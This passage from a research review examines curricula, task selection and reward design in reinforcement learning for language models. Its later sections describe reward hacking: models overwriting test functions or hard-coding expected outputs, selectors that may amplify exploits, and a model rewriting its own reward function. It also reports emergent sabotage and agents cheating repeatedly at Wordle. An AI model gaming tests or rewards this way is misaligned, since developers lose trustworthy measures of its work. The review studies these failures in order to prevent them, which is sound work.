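Easy problems matter when the hard ones give no reward. Qwen scored zero on every level of Blocksworld after training only on the hard level. When the training mixture also included trivial, easy and medium problems, it could solve some hard ones, even if the problems came in random order. Much of the benefit credited to curricula may therefore come from including easy tasks rather than from their order. But too many easy problems can also hurt. The cosine schedule kept both models on easy Blocksworld problems for so long that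 they never learned the hard ones.

Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hardest task. The proof assumes that direct training takes m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage. In their three-stage example, the first two stages together take 77% as many samples as the last, so the curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training if m is above 1.77. They set m to 1.8. The theorem doesn't establish how large m is in practice, and it doesn't cover uniform sampling from all the levels.

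### Filtering out useless tasks

A still simpler rule drops the tasks that the learner always or never solves and picks at random among the rest. It doesn't require choosing a best difficulty or estimating progress. DAPO's resampling is one such filter.

In Parashar and colleagues' experiments, this filter raised Qwen's score with the cosine schedule on medium Blocksworld problems from 15.5% with ordinary GRPO to 96.4% with DAPO. DAPO scored 89.3% without a schedule and 98.8% with the bell curve. On medium MATH problems, DAPO scored 64.5% with the cosine schedule, 63.3% without a schedule and 64.4% with the bell curve. With the filter, a schedule still helped, but by much less than the gap between a bad schedule and a good one without the filter.

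Foster and colleagues' system draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The baseline runs the same algorithm on randomly chosen questions.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Accuracy without and with selection | Reduction in steps to reach the old best |
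|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% → 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 51.1% → 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% → 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% → 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed mathematics) | 35.5% → 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The gains are modest but consistent. Counting training steps overstates the speed-up when the extra attempts take long to generate. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so using 2.5 times fewer steps on MATH cuts training time by about half. VinePPO already generates hundreds of attempts per question, and the selection added only 2.5% to the time per step. The baseline includes questions that the model always or never solves, which are useless for training, so these results don't separate the benefit of excluding those questions from the benefit of preferring ones of middling difficulty.

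### Choosing the tasks and ordering them

A hand-designed curriculum consists of a set of tasks and an order. In June 2026, Liu and David ran a test, described in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, that helps to separate the effects of the two. A simulated fire engine had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without entering a burning square. A search program altered the hardest map to produce five easier ones, spread across the range of difficulty. The learner trained on the six maps from easiest to hardest. For comparison, other learners trained on 30 randomly generated sequences of six maps, either in the order generated or sorted by difficulty.

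| Training steps per map | Hardest map only | Random sequences | Random sequences, sorted | Designed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 47% | 43% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

The figures are success rates on the hardest map. Sorting the random sequences made almost no difference, so the designed sequence's lead must come mainly from its choice of maps. Its maps were variations on the final one, and the learner used a table of values for each square, so whatever it learned about a safe square carried over directly. Neural networks may not transfer skills as directly. The last two maps alone weren't enough preparation, but the last three were. At least one map that was moderate by the difficulty measure, a count of safe paths, proved hard to learn. The designed sequence was fixed, so the experiment shows the value of well-chosen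 tasks but doesn't test adaptive selection.

Task order can matter more in other settings. *CURE-Med* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on medical questions, starting with widely used languages and ending with those that have little text. Reversing the order lowered accuracy and language consistency at all three model sizes, over three runs each. Chen and colleagues found that training on Countdown from hard to easy did much worse than random order. These results show that a bad order can do harm, but they do not show that a good order beats a random one.

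The broadest comparison of orders comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written solutions and there is no reward. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted 20,000 mathematics problems by several measures of difficulty and trained three models on them in ascending and descending order. The better direction depended on the model, the test and the measure. When they sorted by p(1 − p), starting with the most variable problems gave better results than ending with them in 12 of 15 comparisons, and better results than random order in 13. Each test had 512 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

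Jia and colleagues also trained a model on only one third of the problems at a time. The middle third by p(1 − p) generally helped more than the third with the highest values, which is evidence against one half being the ideal success rate. But none of their experiments used reinforcement learning, and the reason for preferring one half comes from how reinforcement learning turns rewards into updates. A model that imitates correct solutions can learn even from problems it never solves by itself. In another fine-tuning experiment, run with a single random seed and reported in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order matched or beat the planned order's best score at three of five stages, though it made training less stable.

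### What developers report from full training runs

Developers of large models describe their task mixtures more often than they test them. Yu and colleagues note that the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Tulu 3 describe reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, but don't focus on adapting the mixture as the model changes. According to Parashar and colleagues, some developers train on easy tasks first and switch to hard ones after a fixed number of steps. A successful model shows that such a recipe can work, but developers would need to compare it with a model trained on the tasks in a different order to tell whether the order helped.

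*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, compares random and ordered data in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text and receives no reward. It reports on two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. One saw documents in random order, and the other saw ordinary text ordered by increasing vocabulary complexity. Both were scored by how many bits they needed to encode each byte of test material, where lower is better. The ordered run scored 0.81 on code and 0.94 on mathematics, compared with 1.99 and 0.97 for the random run, but it was worse by 0.03 to 0.09 on three general tests.

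The large gain on code is hard to attribute to the curriculum. The developers shuffled the code and mathematics documents in both runs and sorted only the ordinary text. They also removed documents with extreme complexity scores, many of them garbled, from the ordered run, so the two runs differed in content as well as order.

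## Reward hacking when curricula and rewards change during training

The order of training tasks affects how soon a model learns to cheat, as well as what it learns to solve. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task. A model that trains on programming problems can do this by tampering with the tests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs to find out what determines when cheating takes over.

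### Training runs with a deliberate loophole

One study used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. Each program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check included as a deliberate loophole.

The loophole had two versions. In Overwrite, the prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the model's program, but the model is never shown that function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the weaker check runs that version instead. In Lazy, the prompt includes a few example tests and the weaker check runs only those, so the model can pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. All but 20 of the runs used Overwrite.

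Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. If a run never reaches that share, they count its last step as the onset.

Some models that cheated more often before training took much longer to reach the onset of reward hacking than models that cheated less. Changing the learning rate, the task order or the number of attempts per problem also shifted the onset. More attempts tended to make it earlier, probably because a rare cheat is then more likely to occur and be rewarded. If each attempt has a 1% chance of cheating, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

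### Predicting the onset without training

One run with the larger model takes about 49 GPU-hours, so testing many training plans this way is expensive. SimHack is a simulator that leaves out the neural network. For each problem it stores only the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct program, a cheat, and anything else. A simulation works as follows:

1. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities from the model's attempts before training, 1,024 per problem for Overwrite.
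2. The simulator takes the next problems in the planned order and draws outcomes at random from their stored probabilities.
3. It works out how strongly GRPO would reinforce each outcome, then updates the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch.

In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch, so a successful cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fit these effects to real reference runs by maximising the simulator's probability of the behaviour recorded at each step.

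The main test used a simulator fitted on ten runs of the small model, all with the same random task order. The simulator then predicted the onset for eight training plans with the larger model, using 100 simulations of each plan. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Medians from five real runs of the same plan were less accurate, with an error of 23.5%, because onsets vary a lot between runs. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take.

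The average slightly understates the simulator's error because it includes the plan with a lower learning rate. For that plan, the error was exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs, probably because most runs never reached the onset and so had the same value. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

### Eight task orders

Deng and colleagues next used the simulator to choose a task order. Their four baselines were a random order, the most cheat-prone problems first, those problems last, and the easiest problems first. They also designed orders by hand to delay cheating and kept four that did well in simulation. Then they trained the model with all eight orders.

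The four chosen orders delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with the baselines, so training lasted nearly twice as long before cheating took over. Honest accuracy, the share of attempts that solved the problem without cheating, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 41.9%. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy before each run's onset, as if a developer had stopped training when cheating took over, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

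Reward hacking began earlier with the easy-first order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, where correct programs are rare and compete little with cheats. GRPO's arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose one of 16 attempts cheats successfully. If eight others are correct and seven fail, the cheat has an advantage of 0.88, the same as each correct program. If all the others fail, the cheat's advantage is 3.87, and there is no correct program to reinforce.

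The simulator can also estimate which problems spread cheating most. In the Lazy version, faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated, so counting the most frequent failures before training would have missed the danger. The problem with the largest estimated effect on others is to count the ways to colour a grid. In one attempt, the model wrote a program that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

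Deng and colleagues fixed every task order before training began. They found that order matters, but they didn't test an online selector, which reorders the tasks as the model learns.

### How a selector could amplify an exploit

An online selector might make cheating worse, though this is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result. Many selectors favour tasks with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. A selector that calculates p from the training reward counts a successful cheat as a success. If a task is too hard to solve honestly but a cheat works 2% of the time, its score is 0.02. Once the cheat works 50% of the time, the score is 0.25, about thirteen times higher. The selector then picks the task more often, and the extra practice makes the cheat more frequent.

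How much this matters depends on the other tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the selector draws them in proportion to p(1 − p). The model honestly solves each of 90 tasks in a constant 10% of attempts, and it can pass the other ten only by cheating.

| Success rate of the cheat | Score of each exploitable task | Share of practice on the ten exploitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 2.4% |
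| 10% | 0.09 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 23.6% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 10.0% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 2.4% |

Uniform sampling would give the exploitable tasks 10% of the practice throughout. The selector gives them less while the cheat is rare and more once it works between 10% and 90% of the time. It could delay the discovery of a cheat but speed up its spread, so the net effect on the onset isn't obvious. Above 90%, the selector samples these tasks less often, but that doesn't undo what the model has learned. If the cheat has begun to work on other hard tasks, their scores will rise too.

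Other selection criteria would respond differently. The average absolute advantage, 2√(p(1 − p)), is only 3.6 times as high at a success rate p of 50% as at 2%. Selecting for learning progress would favour a task just as the cheat spreads, because learning progress is highest while the success rate is climbing fastest. A filter that only drops tasks the model always or never passes would let an exploitable task in after its first successful cheat, but wouldn't give it extra weight afterwards.

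Deng and colleagues' Overwrite problems would suit a test of whether selectors amplify exploits. One group of models would train with a p(1 − p) selector that calculates p from the training reward, and a second with uniform sampling. A third would use the same selector as the first but calculate p from the real tests, so that cheats count as failures. A fourth would repeat the task orders recorded in the first group, to separate the effect of responding to the learner from the effect of the order itself. If selectors amplify exploits, the first group should reach the onset of hacking before the second and third, and its training should shift towards exploitable problems before that onset. SimHack could provide a first check that needs little compute, since it already tracks every problem's success rate.

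### Rewriting the criteria during training

Changing the reward could also counter cheating, if the new reward penalizes exploits the model has learned. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tried this with a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. As in Lan and colleagues' experiment, a judge model scores each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question.

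At every training step, GPT-4.1 compares several of the model's answers to a question and writes new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths that the current rubric misses, and negative criteria describe bad habits, including reward hacking. For example, the model might copy passages word for word from its sources to make its citations look precise, and a negative criterion can lower the score of such answers. If a rubric has two positive criteria with a weight of 1 and one negative criterion with a weight of −1, a copied answer that meets all three scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, while the same answer without the copying scores 1.

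To keep the rubric short, a selector drops new criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the largest standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of answers that meet it, so the selector prefers criteria that about half of the answers meet. If every answer copies its sources, the negative criterion that penalizes copying gives them all the same score, and the selector drops it. GRPO couldn't have learned from that criterion, because it learns from differences between the answers' scores. The rewriting therefore has to add a criterion against a bad habit while some of the answers still avoid it.

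Training without the new criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues gained about as much by improving a fixed rubric. In shorter runs, the average score was 56.7 with rubrics written after a web search, 55.6 with rubrics written without one, and 54.8 with a single general rubric. The scores measure answer quality, not how often the model cheated, so the new criteria may have helped mainly by adding knowledge the model had found during its searches.

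### Retraining the reward model between rounds

When the reward model is fixed, its score almost always rises during training, but answer quality as people would judge it improves only for a while and then often gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, which researchers call over-optimisation. One cause is that the reward model learned from the original language model's answers and becomes less reliable as training produces different ones. Developers can collect new comparisons of the latest answers and retrain the reward model before the next round.

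*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every method. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure "true" quality at every point.

Retraining the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, true quality collapsed and the average score dropped below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the average score stayed positive at the same distance. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the benefit didn't come only from more data. Most of the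 improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

These results depended on restarting each round from the original language model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even with a new reward model. Its answers had also become less varied, which gave training fewer different answers to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final models produced steady improvement, but scores stayed below those from full restarts, and the worst runs didn't recover.

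Most adaptive selectors that use one shared policy continue training from the latest model, so a better reward in the next stage may come too late if the current stage has already badly damaged it. Developers who have saved earlier checkpoints still need a trustworthy measure of quality to choose which one to restore.

### Learners that supply their own reward

Some methods use no outside judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The most common final answer counted as correct, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1. Because the model's own answers determine which answer earns the reward, the reward changes with the model at every step, and the process is riggable.

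On two of three training sets, the best results from training on the model's own reward roughly matched those from training with the correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with correct answers. Then accuracy collapsed while the model's own reward jumped, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

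*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an even clearer case. After 846 steps of similar training on science questions, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. It earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

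*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. In nearly all settings, performance rose early and then fell, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, a bias that LASeR's scores might also have. Rewarding average certainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

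They explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever answer the model already gives most often. In their analysis, a full round of optimisation multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57% after one round and 73% after two, whether or not it is correct. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its most common answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer the model already gave.

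Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. First, they stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Second, they took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so the learner could not influence its reward. Training was much more stable than with updated answers, and performance was about the same. Third, they trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Reward hacking then began much later, and performance was comparable to that from training on the whole set with correct answers.

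This last result only appears to conflict with SimHack, where putting easy problems first made cheating start earlier. Shafayat and colleagues left the hard problems out, while SimHack's easy-first order just postponed them. In both experiments, training on hard problems, where the model rarely succeeds honestly, seems to have encouraged cheating.

### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to two competing effects. Training makes the model more confident in its preferred answer to each problem, but it also strengthens any bias that pushes all the answers the same way, such as a tendency to answer 0. With more problems, each one receives a smaller share of the training, so the model takes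 longer to settle on separate answers. The shared bias doesn't slow down, because it is reinforced by every problem.

In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins when

λ² × N × ln(F\* / F(a)) > about 2.6

N is the number of problems, and λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each one. F(a) is how fast a problem sharpens at its initial level of confidence a, and F\* is the fastest it can sharpen. Halving λ makes the critical number of problems four times as large. A model that starts unsure has a small F(a), so it collapses with fewer problems. The formula applies to models that are undecided at the start. If the model is already confident enough on every problem, its answers resist the shared bias and the simplified model never collapses.

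Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. A bonus for a varied overall mix of answers stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but the instability moved to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a more successful change, which also compares the model's answers with those it gives to rephrased questions. Voting accuracy stayed stable in tests where it declined sharply under ordinary majority voting. The method makes collapse harder to reach, but a model that answered 0 to every question would still earn the full reward.

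### When a self-supplied reward can work

Majority votes help even though they are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the updates from a whole batch of problems, and errors partly cancel if they push the network in unrelated directions. Thirty errors of size 1 add up to only about 5.5 if their directions are unrelated, compared with 30 if they all have the same direction.

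On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in practically the same direction as the update from correct answers. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made success more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct rewards shrank the update but left its direction unchanged. When Wilson and colleagues instead chose the same share by a common rule, penalizing the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in its original direction.

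They expect self-supplied rewards to fail when many problems share an error or when training returns to the same problems until errors accumulate. A selector could cause both by repeatedly choosing problems where the same flaw earns reward, which would fill the batch with errors that push training in the same direction. This is an inference from their analysis, since their experiments didn't use a selector.

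Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a formal guarantee for a model that rewards each answer by its own log-probability. After T rounds with n examples each, the chance that the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is, apart from constants and logarithms, no more than

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the initial model's probability for its top (most probable) answer, so it is large when these probabilities are low. The constant c is the lowest probability of any top answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most probable one. The theorem requires c and γ to be positive. It also assumes that the network can represent the best solution to each round's training objective and that β, which controls how far the model moves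 in a round, is small enough.

Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially. But c also covers the initial model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the second term in the brackets never exceeds the first. Repeating the rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. If the initial model is very unsure, c is tiny and the first term stays large however long training continues.

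The theorem also guarantees that the model is confident, but not that its answers are correct. A model that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty satisfies it. The theorem therefore explains why self-rewarding makes a model consistent, but that consistency is useful only if the model's most likely answers were already good.

### Does switching between rewards prevent over-optimisation?

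Switching should help most when the rewards have different flaws. Suppose each of four reward models overrates a different trick by 1 point, while the other three each subtract 0.5 points for it. A model trained on only one of them gains 1 point by using that reward model's trick. If training switches equally among all four, the same trick lowers the reward by 0.125 points on average, since (1 − 3 × 0.5) / 4 = −0.125. Wolf and colleagues' new reward models probably helped for a similar reason, because each learned from answers that had exploited its predecessor.

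Adaptive selection, however, may not give reward models equal turns. In this example, the trick becomes worthwhile again as soon as one reward model gets more than a third of the training. LASeR used one of its four reward models for about half of the mathematics prompts. If exploiting a reward model also raises the selection criterion, the selector will give that model more turns and remove the protection that switching provided.

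Switching between rewards also doesn't fix flaws that they share. If all the reward models overrate long answers, the model being trained earns extra reward for long answers whichever one is in use. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds had little benefit when the reward models were small. With larger reward models, averaging them or using their lowest score came close to the best method.

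Checking that solving the task earns the most under every candidate reward is also not enough. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which learners earned reward for satisfying simulated needs. The learners began using an easy extra action that reset those needs, and they stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned them more. Once a learner has found an easy source of reward, it may never discover a better one.

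On balance, the evidence supports replacing a reward with one that corrects its mistakes, especially if training restarts from an earlier copy of the model. It gives much less support to switching among existing rewards while training the same model. Shafayat and colleagues got stable results with fixed answers, which shows that a fixed reward can be safer than one that changes as the model learns.

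### Cheating that carries over into later stages

A model that learns to cheat in one stage of training may apply the habit to new tasks, and a later stage with a sound reward may not remove it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, beginning with flattery of a user's political views. Training on the early tasks increased cheating on the later ones. The final model occasionally rewrote its own reward function, which it had never practised in training. Retraining it not to cheat on the early tasks reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

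In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable stopped the wider misbehaviour, although it still learned to cheat.

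*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also finds that cheating spreads between kinds of task. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised cheating in code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The experiments did not test whether a later stage of training with a sound reward would correct this behavior.

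Cheating can also persist without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, and after that they almost always cheated again. The networks didn't change between games, so the repeated cheating came from the record of earlier games. An agent that keeps its memory between tasks could therefore continue to cheat on later tasks even if training never reinforced cheating.

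Detectors transfer between tasks less reliably than cheating does. In the adversarial auditing experiments, detectors trained on sycophancy detected a bias towards long answers fairly well, and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between either of these and cheating in code. A developer whose selector moves a model from writing tasks to programming would need a new detector for the programming stage.
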